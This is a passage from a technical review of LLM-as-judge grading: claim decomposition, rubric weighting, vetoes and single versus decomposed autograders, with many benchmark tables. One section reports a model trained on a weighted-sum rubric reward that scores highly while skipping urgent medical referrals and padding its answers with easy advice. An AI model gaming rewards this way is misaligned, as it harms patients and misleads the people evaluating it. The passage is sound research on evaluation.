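In all three datasets, the other answer to each question was a word-for-word copy of the reference, labelled "supported". Every design graded at least 94% of these copies correctly, so the designs differed mainly on the remaining answers. The table shows the percentage of those that each grader labelled correctly.

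| Dataset and true label | Grader | Answer-side | Holistic | Reference-side | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, partially supported | Opus 4.6 | 55.5 | 70.0 | 95.0 | 80.0 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 16.0 | 46.5 | 87.0 | 61.0 |
| | Gemini Flash Lite | 12.5 | 45.5 | 74.5 | 52.0 |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 43.0 | 62.0 | – | – |
| QAMPARI, partially supported | Opus 4.6 | 95.0 | 98.5 | 99.0 | 96.5 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 86.5 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
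| | Gemini Flash Lite | 90.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.0 |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 92.5 | 99.0 | – | – |
| TruthfulQA, unsupported | Opus 4.6 | 95.0 | 94.0 | 97.0 | 96.0 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 96.0 | 94.0 | 95.5 | 96.0 |
| | Gemini Flash Lite | 93.0 | 87.0 | 91.5 | 93.5 |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 95.0 | 89.0 | – | – |

Over all 400 ASQA rows, the holistic prompt was 7.25 to 15.5 percentage points more accurate than answer-side decomposition. Reference-side decomposition was 12.5 to 21.3 points more accurate than the holistic prompt and used 28–29% more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). With GPT-4.1, reference-side decomposition labelled more rows correctly than the holistic prompt on 84 questions and fewer on one. Answer-side decomposition was 56.5% accurate with GPT-4.1 and 55.0% with Gemini, while calling every answer "supported" would have scored 50%.

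One ASQA question asks when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. The reference gives 28 July 1923 and adds that work on the arch did not begin until October 1928. The partial answer gives only the 1923 date. Opus labeled it "supported" with the answer-side prompt and "partially supported" with the holistic and reference-side prompts. The answer's only claim was true, so the answer-side list contained no errors.

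On TruthfulQA, answer-side decomposition beat the holistic prompt by 0.5 percentage points over all rows with Opus, 1 with GPT-4.1 and about 3 with Gemini. Only Gemini's lead was too consistent to be due to chance. One question asks which side of the road you have to drive on, and the reference answer is that it depends on the country. With the holistic prompt, Opus graded "You have to drive on the right side of the road" as partially supported. With the answer-side prompt, it had to check that one claim against the reference, and it correctly graded the answer as unsupported.

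Reference-side decomposition also caught 91.5–97% of the wrong TruthfulQA answers, which is surprising because it does not check answers for false claims. The likely reason is that a student who states a misconception also omits the reference's point, and the grader catches the omission. The method should miss errors in answers that cover the whole reference and add something false, like the third spoon answer above. Zhang's datasets include no such answers, so the results do not show how much worse a reference-side grader would do on them.

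Making both lists worked less well than making only the reference list. On the partial ASQA answers, two-sided decomposition was 15 to 26 percentage points less accurate, although its prompt included the same instruction to list missing points. Perhaps a long list of supported claims made the model more likely to label the whole answer "supported". One could test this by ignoring the model's verdict and labelling an answer "partially supported" whenever its list of missing points has an entry.

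### Does the reference-side result hold up?

Zhang's labels favour strict graders. Every complete answer is an exact copy of the reference, so a program that only checked whether the two texts were identical could perfectly separate the complete answers from the rest in all three datasets. No complete answer is a paraphrase, so a grader that rejects every paraphrase isn't penalised. The partial ASQA answers are also unlike anything a student would write, because a script produced them by joining each sub-question to its short answer, as in "Which actor killed the man in thelma and louise? Susan Sarandon".

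Breaking down the reference lost most of its advantage when the answers were more natural. Opus and Sonnet each answered 50 ASQA questions, and Zhang labelled the 100 full answers "supported" and shortened versions of them "partially supported". The table gives the percentages of full and shortened answers graded correctly, in that order.

| Grader | Answer-side | Holistic | Reference-side |
|---|---|---|---|
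| Opus 4.6 | 34 / 54 | 30 / 65 | 19 / 78 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48 / 28 | 64 / 49 | 23 / 75 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 66 / 37 | 74 / 49 | 36 / 76 |

The reference-side graders called most answers partially supported, whether or not the script had shortened them. Their overall accuracy was between 48.5% and 56%, and giving every answer that label would have scored 50%. The holistic prompt did better with GPT-4.1 and Gemini and about the same with Opus. However, the labels are noisy. In 25 of the 100 pairs, the "shortened" answer was the full answer with an extra full stop. Some full answers may also have missed part of the reference, so the graders may have been right to call them partially supported.

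The prompts differed in more than which text they broke down. None of the four main prompts defined the three labels, and the answer-side prompt did not mention completeness, so a grader using it had no instruction to lower the verdict for an omission. The holistic prompt mentioned completeness and asked for a list of "unsupported or missing points".

Instructing the grader to consider completeness did not close the gap. On a small ASQA sample, Zhang tried a second answer-side prompt with an instruction to focus on factual accuracy and completeness. Opus scored 78%, the same as with the original wording, while three holistic prompts scored 88–94%. The grader was still instructed to check only the student's claims, and its output still had no field for missing points. A fairer test would use the same definition of "partially supported" in every prompt, for example "every claim is true, but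 the answer omits a point in the reference".

The most serious doubt is whether the benchmark's labels are a sound standard. Zhang labelled 60 rows by hand, 20 from each dataset, asking only whether each answer was factually correct given the question and reference. These labels matched the benchmark's on all the TruthfulQA and QAMPARI rows but on only 11 of the 20 ASQA rows. In all nine disagreements, the benchmark label was "partially supported" and Zhang's was "supported". One of these answers names David Fielding as the actor who played Zordon in the early episodes of *Power Rangers*, and loses credit because the reference also covers a later voice actor and a film.

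The next table shows how many of the 60 rows each design labelled correctly. The count before the arrow uses the benchmark's labels, and the count after it uses Zhang's.

| Design | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-side | 53 → 54 | 49 → 54 | 48 → 55 |
| Holistic | 55 → 52 | 50 → 53 | 50 → 53 |
| Reference-side | 59 → 50 | 56 → 51 | 55 → 52 |

The order reverses for all three graders. Because only nine labels changed, the shifts also show how the graders handled those nine answers. Opus, for example, must have marked all nine as partially supported with the reference-side prompt. If no grader marked any of them as unsupported, every design got between 47 and 50 of the other 51 rows right, so nearly all the difference between designs came from answers that Zhang considered correct. The sample is small, and its one annotator may have known the benchmark labels.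 Still, the result suggests that reference-side decomposition applies a strict standard of completeness more faithfully, which helps only if the teacher wants that standard.

### Scoring accuracy and coverage separately

A grader can also keep the two lists apart and report a score for each. DeCE, which Thomson Reuters researchers developed to evaluate legal answers, works this way. Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, used reference answers that legal editors had divided into required information and helpful information, such as supporting cases. The procedure has four steps:

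1. An LLM lists the factual elements in the answer.
2. It checks whether the reference, including the helpful part, supports each element. The share that it supports is the precision.
3. It turns the required part of the reference into a list of criteria.
4. It checks whether the answer satisfies each criterion. The share satisfied is the recall.

An answer therefore loses nothing by leaving out a helpful case, and loses nothing by citing one. In an example about medical malpractice claims in Minnesota, the reference supported four of the answer's six elements, and the answer satisfied three of four criteria. Its precision was 0.67 and its recall 0.75. Yu and colleagues also combined the two into a score that gives recall more weight:

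$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P+R} = \frac{5 \times 0.67 \times 0.75}{4 \times 0.67 + 0.75} = 0.73$$

Legal experts scored 100 answers for precision and recall, and the table gives the correlation between each method's scores and theirs. GPTScore and G-Eval rate precision and recall directly, while RAGChecker lists the claims in both the answer and the reference but treats them as equally important. All four methods used the same underlying model.

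| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| DeCE | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| GPTScore | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| G-Eval | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| RAGChecker | 0.62 | 0.39 |

DeCE was no better than GPTScore on precision, so its advantage is in finding omissions. RAGChecker's low recall figure suggests that listing the reference's claims is not enough, and that it matters which of them the grader treats as required. The recall comparison may also have favored DeCE, because the experts also scored recall by whether answers satisfied criteria.

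The paper's headline comparison is less informative, because each method agreed best with experts when they graded in the same way. DeCE's combined score had a correlation of 0.78 with the experts' combined score, against 0.35 for an LLM that gave each answer a single mark from 0 to 4. But when the experts also gave single marks to a set of answers, the LLM's marks had a correlation of 0.59 with theirs, against 0.46 for DeCE's combined score. Correlations also do not show whether DeCE would put the line between partial and full credit in the right place.

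The precision scores can also understate an answer's quality. The single-mark LLM gave 71% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers the top mark, yet Gemini's median precision was only about 0.42. Yu and colleagues point out that legal questions often have several valid lines of argument and that no reference lists them all, so the scoring treats a sound but unlisted authority as unsupported.

Reference lists need checking too. Experts reviewed the 979 LLM-written criteria, changed 12% of them, deleted seven and added 20. One criterion required either of two named cases, and the experts changed it to also accept any other relevant case that established the same principles. The additions matter because a reference-side grader cannot detect that an answer omits a point if the point is missing from its list.

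### Choosing a list for each boundary

Whether a grader should list the claims in the reference or those in the answer depends on what lowers the grade. If an answer drops from "correct" to "partially correct" because something is missing, the grader should list the reference's claims, and if it drops because something in it is false, the grader should list the answer's claims. The labels in *Fin-RATE* (2026), a test of questions about company filings, make the choice easy. "Partial" means factually sound but missing key information, and "incorrect" means containing factual errors or contradictions. A grader given only the phrase "partly right" cannot tell which list to make.

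For the five-way labels, the rule works out as follows.

| Boundary | What separates the categories | What to list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and partially correct | Whether a required point is missing | Required points in the reference |
| Partially correct and irrelevant | Whether the answer makes any required point | Required points in the reference |
| Partially correct and contradictory, if only opposing the reference counts | Whether the answer denies a point | Points in the reference, with "contradicted" as a possible verdict |
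| Partially correct and contradictory, if any false statement counts | Whether the answer says anything false | Claims in the answer |

A grader with a reference list can thus detect some false claims if it can mark each point as made, missing or contradicted. SciEntsBank's annotators did much the same with their facets. *Judge Like Human Examiners* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also checks each reference point once for coverage and once for contradiction. On seven of its ten datasets, coverage matched the ranking of answers more closely than contradiction did, although GPT-4o had produced the rankings. For the answer "Metal takes heat from your hand faster because it's colder to begin with", a grader using this kind of list would mark the temperature point as contradicted. It would still miss the claim about shininess, which concerns neither point.

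A teacher who expects a misconception can add it to the list. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) describes lists with must-have, should-have and avoid items. "Says that shininess makes metal feel colder" could be an avoid item, and the grader would then find that mistake without listing everything the student wrote. The grader would still need to list the student's claims only to catch false ones the teacher didn't expect.

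Before using a reference list, someone has to remove the details that a good answer may leave out. If the teacher only wants to know when work on the Sydney Harbour Bridge began, the date of the arch should not be on the list. Each remaining point also needs careful wording, because it can still be hard to judge whether an answer makes that point. In *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025), an LLM checking answers for individual facts chose "partial support" more often than human assessors did. A three-way verdict on each point could therefore bring back the drift towards the middle that the list is meant to prevent.

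The grader needs both lists when omissions and unexpected false claims both matter. Zhang's results are a reason to make the lists in separate calls, as DeCE does, rather than in a single prompt. Neither study tested whether separate calls would recover the accuracy that the two-sided prompt lost.

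## Combining several verdicts into one grade

Two graders can find the same mistakes in an answer and still give it different grades. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared teaching assistants with an LLM grader on 30 students' solutions to a five-part proof problem. When judging the quality of a solution, graduate and undergraduate assistants chose the same rubric level 87% of the time, but graduate assistants and the LLM did so only 67%. The LLM often spotted real mistakes but chose a lower level for them, probably because the rubric left graders to decide whether a mistake was "major" or "minor". A fixed rule for turning verdicts into a grade moves that decision from the grader to whoever chooses the rule.

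### The same verdicts under different rules

Suppose a grader checks answers to the spoon question against four criteria. The answer should say that the spoons have the same temperature, say that metal takes heat from the hand faster, contain no false statements, and mention wood. The last is a minor criterion that a teacher might add to encourage full explanations. There are five main ways to combine the verdicts:

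- All must pass: an answer is correct only if it meets every criterion.
- Weighted sum with cut-offs: each criterion is worth some points, and the total decides the grade. Here temperature is worth 3 points, heat 4, no false statements 2 and wood 1, and a correct answer needs at least 8.
- Veto: a false statement makes the answer incorrect, whatever else it says. Otherwise the weighted sum applies.
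- Learned combination: a program finds the formula that best reproduces grades that teachers have already given.
- Overall judgement: an LLM reads the verdicts and chooses a grade.

For the learned combination, suppose that the teachers' grades lead to this formula:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(-5 + T + 3H + 3F)$$

$T$, $H$ and $F$ are 1 if the answer meets the temperature, heat and no-false-statements criteria, and 0 if it doesn't. As before, $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. Wood is absent because it made no difference to these teachers' grades. The table applies the first four rules to three invented answers. Each answer makes at least one correct point, so if it isn't graded correct, it is graded partially correct ("partial") unless a veto applies.

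| Student's answer | Criteria failed | All must pass | Weighted sum | Veto | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They're the same temperature, but metal takes heat from your hand faster. | Wood | Partial | Correct (9) | Correct | Correct (88%) |
| They're the same temperature, but metal takes heat from your hand faster because it's shiny. | No false statements, wood | Partial | Partial (7) | Incorrect | Partial (27%) |
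| Metal takes heat from your hand faster than wood does. | Temperature | Partial | Partial (7) | Partial | Correct (73%) |

The second and third answers both score 7, so no cut-off can separate them. Lowering the cut-off from 8 to 7 would mark both correct, including the one with the false reason. Zhao and Li's average of five dimension scores has the same weakness, since it is a weighted sum with equal weights.

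The table leaves out the overall judgement because no formula predicts it. An LLM might overlook the missing mention of wood in the first answer, and it might treat the shininess in the second as a slip or a serious misconception, which is again the choice between "minor" and "major".

Vetoes can be more or less strict. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the score by the verdict on each hard constraint, so a single 0 makes the whole score zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the score to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Under either rule, one wrong verdict can reduce a good answer's score to zero. For example, if a grader wrongly finds a false statement in 10% of sound answers, a veto on false statements rejects that 10%.

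### How strict "all must pass" is

Requiring every criterion to pass also makes good answers pay for the grader's mistakes, which accumulate as they do in a decision tree. Suppose that a correct answer has three necessary parts and that the grader judges each part correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. A student who gets all three parts right passes all three checks with probability

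$$0.9^3 = 0.73$$

The grader would mark down 27% of complete answers if its errors are independent, and fewer if they fall on the same answers. With ten parts and independent errors, it would mark down 65%.

One could instead require any two of the three parts. The table shows how often an answer would be graded correct under each rule.

| Parts the answer contains | All three must pass | Two must pass |
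|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 97% |
| 2 | 8% | 83% |
| 1 | 1% | 17% |

The looser rule accepts nearly all the complete answers, but it also accepts most answers that leave out a part. It moves the decision boundary without making the grader better at telling complete answers from incomplete ones.

More accurate verdicts would help. In *AsymmetryZero* (2026), a panel of LLM judges votes on each criterion, which passes only with a strict majority. If three independent judges were each right 90% of the time, their majority would be right 97% of the time, and 92% of complete answers would pass all three checks. Two judges would do worse than one because a tie counts as a failure. Both would have to accept the answer on every check, and only 53% of complete answers would pass. Real judges share mistakes, as Zhao and Li's three models did, so a panel of three would gain less than calculated here.

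### Splitting a criterion into necessary parts

The criterion "Explains why the metal spoon feels colder" has two necessary parts, the equal temperatures and the faster heat flow. A part is necessary if an answer cannot meet the parent criterion without it. Mentioning wood is not necessary, and the first answer in the earlier table would lose its grade if a grader required it.

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, automated this kind of splitting with a system called ARTS-Hybrid. An LLM leaves a criterion alone if it contains one requirement that a grader can judge by itself, and otherwise proposes several ways to divide it. The system rejects divisions whose parts overlap or fail to cover the parent. To help choose among the rest, two LLM judges estimate the probability $p_i$ that a sample answer satisfies each of the $n$ parts, and the system combines these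 estimates as

$$z = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i^{-8}\right)^{-1/8}$$

The formula gives a result close to the lowest value. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.23, while their average is 0.67, so two strong parts cannot make up for a weak one. Three probabilities of 0.9 give 0.9, while multiplying them gives 0.73, so the formula doesn't penalise a criterion just for having more parts. However, Qian and colleagues use it only to choose how to split a criterion. The final score is a weighted sum of the smallest parts, so an answer can still make up for a missing necessary part with points from elsewhere.

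Another experiment tested how a grader should use the parent criterion when checking its parts. LLM judges received good answers that had been edited to break particular criteria, and had to identify exactly which criteria were broken. For answers with faults under several parents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 24% of the time when it checked each part alone. When it first picked out the parents that looked faulty and checked only their parts, it was right 16% of the time, because missing a faulty parent meant skipping all of its parts. When it checked every part with the parent shown as context, it was right 28% of the time. Llama 3.1 405B did better overall, but the three methods ranked in the same order.

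### Where the weights come from

With equal weights, minor criteria can outweigh an essential one. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a wrong answer about the capital of France scores higher than a right one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. In another example, three overlapping criteria reward the same recommendation three times.

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to have an LLM compare the importance of the criteria two at a time. The LLM is given each pair in both orders, and a criterion counts as more important only if the LLM picks it both times. The method assumes that the more important criterion in a pair should weigh a fixed number of times as much as the other, and it finds the weights that best fit all the comparisons. They report that these weights predicted human preferences more accurately than equal weights on six benchmarks.

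Even with better weights, an answer that fails the essential criterion can score as well as one that meets it. If the essential criterion counts twice as much as each of two minor ones, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. A wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing then ties with the correct answer "Paris" on its own. Adding a third minor criterion that the wrong answer also meets would put it ahead. If nothing should make up for a wrong answer, a veto for failing the essential criterion is safer than a large weight.

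When there are enough human grades, regression can estimate the weights. *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026) notes that LLM scores tend to bunch in the middle of the scale, and instead weights each criterion by how well its scores separate answers. However, a criterion can separate answers well without mattering much to a teacher. The grade can also be the sum of the judge's probabilities that each criterion is met, rather than of its yes-or-no verdicts. According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), confident judges give probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that the total changes little.

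Qian and colleagues found that the choice of weights hardly mattered. They combined the same criteria and verdicts in four ways, with different weights and with or without the tree of parent criteria. Accuracy at picking the better of two responses stayed between 72% and 73% with one judge and between 71% and 73% with another. This need not contradict Yang and colleagues, because they started from equal weights, whereas Qian and colleagues' simplest scheme already had an LLM rate each criterion's importance from 1 to 5. The test did not include a veto or an all-must-pass rule, and it needed no cut-offs, which matter a great deal when the result is a grade.

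### When the rubric leaves the outcome open

Many rubrics list criteria without specifying how to trade one off against another. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two replies to someone who asks how to get to campus. Reply A names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. Reply B recommends one way and uses no more than 12 words. Each reply meets two of the four criteria. If the two criteria A meets weigh 0.35 each and the two B meets weigh 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the weights makes B win by the same margin, and the rubric gives no reason to prefer either weighting.

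Pan and colleagues test for this by calculating the result under every weighting that the rubric allows. Let $x_k$ be A's score minus B's on criterion $k$, and let $W$ be the set of allowed weightings. A's lead over B then lies in the interval

$$\left[\min_{w \in W}\sum_k w_k x_k,\ \max_{w \in W}\sum_k w_k x_k\right]$$

A wins if the whole interval is above zero, and B wins if it is all below zero. Otherwise the rubric does not determine a winner, as in the campus example, where the interval runs from −0.4 to 0.4.

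A similar test works for a single grade. Suppose the teacher in the spoon example says only that, out of 10 points, temperature is worth 1 to 4, heat 3 to 5, no false statements 1 to 3, and wood at most 1, and that the cut-off is 8. The first answer scores between 9 and 10, so it is correct whatever the exact weights. The other two can each score from 6 to 9, so their grades depend on the exact weights.

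Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to test whether LLM judges recognise such cases. It has 4,200 pairs of answers to simple tasks, such as comparing two numbers. Five yes-or-no criteria cover correctness, completeness, format, concision and the use of a required word. In 1,345 of the pairs, each answer beats the other on at least one criterion. The judges received the true verdicts, so they only had to combine them. Under the prompt's rules, they could name a winner only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and they could not use majority voting.

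Six models working without step-by-step reasoning made no mistakes when one answer was clearly better or the two were equal, but they named a winner in 9% to 81% of the conflicts. Pan and colleagues then swapped the order of the answers to see which choices were stable. The models chose the same answer in both orders 577 times, and every time it was the one that had won more criteria, as the banned majority rule would dictate.

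Reasoning almost eliminated this error. In a related test, three models with reasoning turned on broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgements. When GPT-6.1-sol judged conflicts from the text of the answers, it named no winner in any of 400 judgements if the prompt contained the rule. When the prompt left the trade-offs open, it named a winner in 176 of 400, and in 119 of those it did not state the assumption that its choice required. The two prompts also asked for different output, so the missing rule may not explain the whole difference.

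Better reasoning can help a model follow a rule, but it cannot supply a trade-off the rubric leaves out. Suppose two teachers use the same rubric, but one values concision over completeness and the other the reverse. The grader receives identical text from both, so if it picks a winner between a concise answer and a more complete one, it will be wrong for one of the teachers. A stronger model might guess which preference is more common, but nothing in the rubric or the answers can confirm the guess. Either the teacher has to state the trade-off, or the grader has to be able to report that the rubric does not settle the choice.

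Stating a trade-off between criteria settles more comparisons, but the added decisions can be less reliable. On HUMAINE, a collection of human comparisons between AI systems, Pan and colleagues required each of four criteria to have between 20% and 40% of the weight. This decided 756 more of the 30,425 comparisons than the rule that the winner can't be worse on any criterion. The new decisions contradicted people's overall preferences 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the decisions that needed no added trade-off. On another collection, MultiPref, they inferred each rater's weights from up to four of that person's earlier choices, and 15% of the new decisions were wrong.

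Errors in the verdicts can matter far more than the rule for combining them. When Pan and colleagues applied the same strict rule to MultiPref raters' own criterion scores, it contradicted those raters' overall preferences in 16 of 2,707 comparisons. When they used the average scores of three other raters instead, it contradicted the original raters' preferences in 780. People who already prefer an answer may also score it higher on each criterion, which may explain part of the gap.

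### Sums and overall scores

Adding up verdicts can make the result depend less on which LLM does the judging. *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) used three LLM judges to score 16 models on 1,000 conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. When the judges gave one overall score with the checklist in view, the two that differed most gave only 7 of the 16 models the same rank. When the score was the share of criteria met, they agreed on 14, and on all 16 after the researchers removed about a third of the criteria as uninformative or unreliable. The filtering used results from the same 16 models, so 14 is the fairer figure. Agreement doesn't show that the rankings were right. The improvement was also small in one sense, because even the overall scores produced very similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.986.

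The comparison has a different result when the grade is used as a reward to train a model. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions. For each question, an LLM used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria and classed each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. GPT-4o-mini then graded the model's answers in one of two ways. For the fixed sum, it judged each criterion separately, and the verdicts were added using weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 for the four classes. For the overall judgement, it read all the criteria and their classes and gave one score from 1 to 10.

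The overall judgement produced the best results. It beat training on overall scores without a rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that fixed sums are easier to interpret but can be brittle. In their experiment, the judge saw only the criteria, so they did not test an overall judgement made after seeing the verdicts. The two methods also differed in the number of calls and the scale, so the weights may not explain the difference in results.

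However, the weights let an answer score well even if it misses an essential criterion. A rubric with two essential criteria, two important ones, one optional one and one pitfall has a total weight of 4.6. An answer that misses one essential criterion and meets everything else scores 3.6 / 4.6, or 78%, even though the prompt for writing the medical criteria defined an essential criterion with the words "if missing, the response is invalid".

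*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this problem by training Qwen3-4B on medical questions under three rules, with identically worded criteria for each. The table shows two scores on HealthBench. Coverage uses detailed criteria for each case, while appropriateness uses doctor-written criteria that were not used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
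|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Groups of criteria that must all pass | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |

With a weighted sum, a model that misses an urgent referral can regain the points with easy advice, such as a reminder to drink water. Grouping the criteria or giving one overall score reduced the damage, but appropriateness still fell well below the untrained model's. The improvement probably didn't come from strictness, since in a version with rewritten groups, partial credit for each group did about as well as requiring every criterion in it (36.3 and 36.8). On science questions, changing the rule without rewriting the criteria recovered little. Training also gives a model hundreds of steps to adapt to the rule, so a sum that works badly as a reward may still be adequate for marking students' answers.

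*AdvancedIF* (2025) found that the best reward for training a model to follow instructions was one that required a response to meet every criterion. Llama 4 Maverick scored 51.4 before training and 58.1 after training with this reward. It reached 53.6 when the reward was the share of criteria met, and 55.7 with an equal mix of the two. The benchmark also gives credit only to responses that meet every criterion, which favours a model trained on the same rule.

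## Whether splitting beats a single rubric

A grader that reads the whole rubric and returns one grade needs only one call and no rule for combining verdicts. Splitting the judgement costs more, so on accuracy alone it is worth the money only if it produces better grades. Direct comparisons have mostly found that it doesn't. However, the largest losses come from an experiment that also changed the criteria and the scoring rule.

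### The RAND comparison

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested five ways of using an LLM to score open-ended answers. RAND, an American research institute, published the study in April 2026. The methods were:

- Single rubric: one call contains the task, the full scoring scale and the answer, and the grader returns one score.
- Metaprompting: an LLM first rewrites the rubric, adding an expert persona, decision rules and examples.
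- List of items: the grader checks one item per call and gives it 0 or 1, and the total is the score.
- Criteria decomposition: an LLM turns the rubric into a tree of criteria and sub-criteria. The grader scores each sub-criterion, and a weighted sum gives the result.
- Prompt optimization: a program called DSPy searches for the prompt that gives the smallest error on practice examples.

Experts had already scored all four datasets. Dev and colleagues tested only one of the two splitting methods on each.

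| Dataset | What the experts scored | Answers | Scale | Splitting method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | School students' argumentative essays | 235 | 1–6 | Criteria decomposition |
| HarmBench | Chatbot replies to requests for harmful help | 596 | 0–3 | Criteria decomposition |
| BioTAQ | Written answers to specialized biology questions | 48 | One point per item, 1–22 items | List of items |
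| TwistDNA | Logs of AI agents doing a biology task on a computer | 70 | 0–6 | List of items |

The graders were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, the "mini" versions of both, and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Dev and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, because they are expensive and slow and their results are less repeatable. They measured mean absolute error, the average distance between a grader's score and the experts' score, and normalized it to make the four scales comparable. If they divided by the width of the scale, an error of 0.12 on PERSUADE is about 0.6 of a grade.

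| Grader | PERSUADE, single | PERSUADE, decomposed | HarmBench, single | HarmBench, decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.133 | 0.387 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.098 | 0.235 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 | 0.142 | 0.114 | 0.218 |
| GPT-4o | 0.119 | 0.155 | 0.105 | 0.196 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 | 0.167 | 0.146 | 0.251 |

The single rubric had the lower error in all ten comparisons. On HarmBench, the two methods' 95% confidence intervals don't overlap for any model. On PERSUADE, the gaps are smaller, and the intervals overlap for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini.

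The list-of-items results are less one-sided.

| Grader | BioTAQ, single | BioTAQ, list of items | TwistDNA, single | TwistDNA, list of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.060 | 0.081 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.038 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.041 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.045 | 0.076 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.105 | 0.131 |

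On BioTAQ, grading one item at a time helped the three models that did worst with the single rubric and slightly hurt the two that did best. With 48 answers, only Claude 3.5 Haiku's improvement is large compared with the uncertainty. Item-by-item grading also narrowed the differences between models, with errors from 0.136 to 0.155, compared with 0.120 to 0.263 for the single rubric. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models struggle to handle many criteria in one prompt. The TwistDNA results don't fit that explanation, because item-by-item grading increased the error of all five models on that dataset, including the weakest.

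### What else changed in the decomposed version

OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the criteria for the decomposed graders, and Dev and colleagues tuned the weights on 85 synthetic samples. They print one tree for PERSUADE, with these weights:

| Sub-criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Critical thinking and point of view | 0.28 |
| Use of evidence and support | 0.15 |
| Structure and coherence | 0.49 |
| Language use and mechanics | 0.08 |

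The evidence criterion requires evidence "from source texts". The original rubric doesn't mention source texts, and the study's instructions to human graders say the essays don't need any. A grader that applied the criterion literally would give a 1 for evidence to an essay that argued well from the student's own experience. If the essay deserved a 5 on every criterion, its weighted score would drop by 0.15 × 4 = 0.6 of a grade, about as much as the single-rubric grader's average error. Human reviewers checked the criteria as part of the procedure but found nothing to change.

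The weighted sum also departs from the original rubric, which gives a 2 to an essay with "one or more" of several serious weaknesses. Under that rule, very bad grammar can be enough to hold an essay down. In the tree, an essay with a 2 for language and a 5 for everything else scores

$$0.92 \times 5 + 0.08 \times 2 = 4.76$$

which rounds to 5. The HarmBench rubric similarly lists conditions under which a reply doesn't count at all, whereas a weighted sum can give that reply partial credit. Replacing a veto with a sum may explain part of the large loss on HarmBench. The tree in the main PERSUADE test had six sub-criteria, not four, so it may not have had all the faults of the printed one.

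The synthetic samples were a poor guide to borderline answers. GPT-4.1 wrote each one to match a target score, o4-mini scored it, and the pipeline kept it only if the two scores agreed. Borderline answers are the most likely to get two different scores, so this filter would tend to remove them and leave clear cases for tuning the weights. On the synthetic essays, six-part trees written by o4-mini had errors of 0.09 to 0.11 with three of the graders. With decomposition on the real essays, the same graders had errors of 0.14 to 0.18. The weights may have fitted the synthetic essays too closely, or those essays may have been easier to grade.

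### The gain of 9 to 25 points

RAND's headline finding is that the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points, but this is relative to weaker graders, not to decomposition. Those graders were GPT-4.1 nano on TwistDNA and Prometheus 1, an older open model fine-tuned for grading, on HarmBench. They also used the single-rubric prompt, so the figure measures the difference between models, not methods. Four of the five decomposed graders also beat Prometheus, by 11 to 17 points.

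The single rubric beat decomposition by 9 to 25 points on HarmBench, but by only 0.2 to 4.4 points on PERSUADE. Dev and colleagues did not test whether the differences between the two methods were statistically significant.

Some of the results for the other two methods seem to come from broken prompts. With metaprompting on HarmBench, four of the five models had an error of 0.436 or 0.437. With DSPy on TwistDNA, four had an error of 0.188. Different models would rarely match so closely unless the prompt pushed them all towards the same score almost every time. The DSPy prompt printed for PERSUADE gives the score range as 1 to 4, although the scale goes up to 6. These failures provide little evidence about whether a well-written longer rubric would help.

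Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default. For smaller models or long lists of criteria, they suggest trying the list of items and comparing it with the single rubric. The advice suits the models they tested, but their results don't show how decomposition would have done with well-chosen criteria and a better combining rule.

### Separate calls with reasoning models

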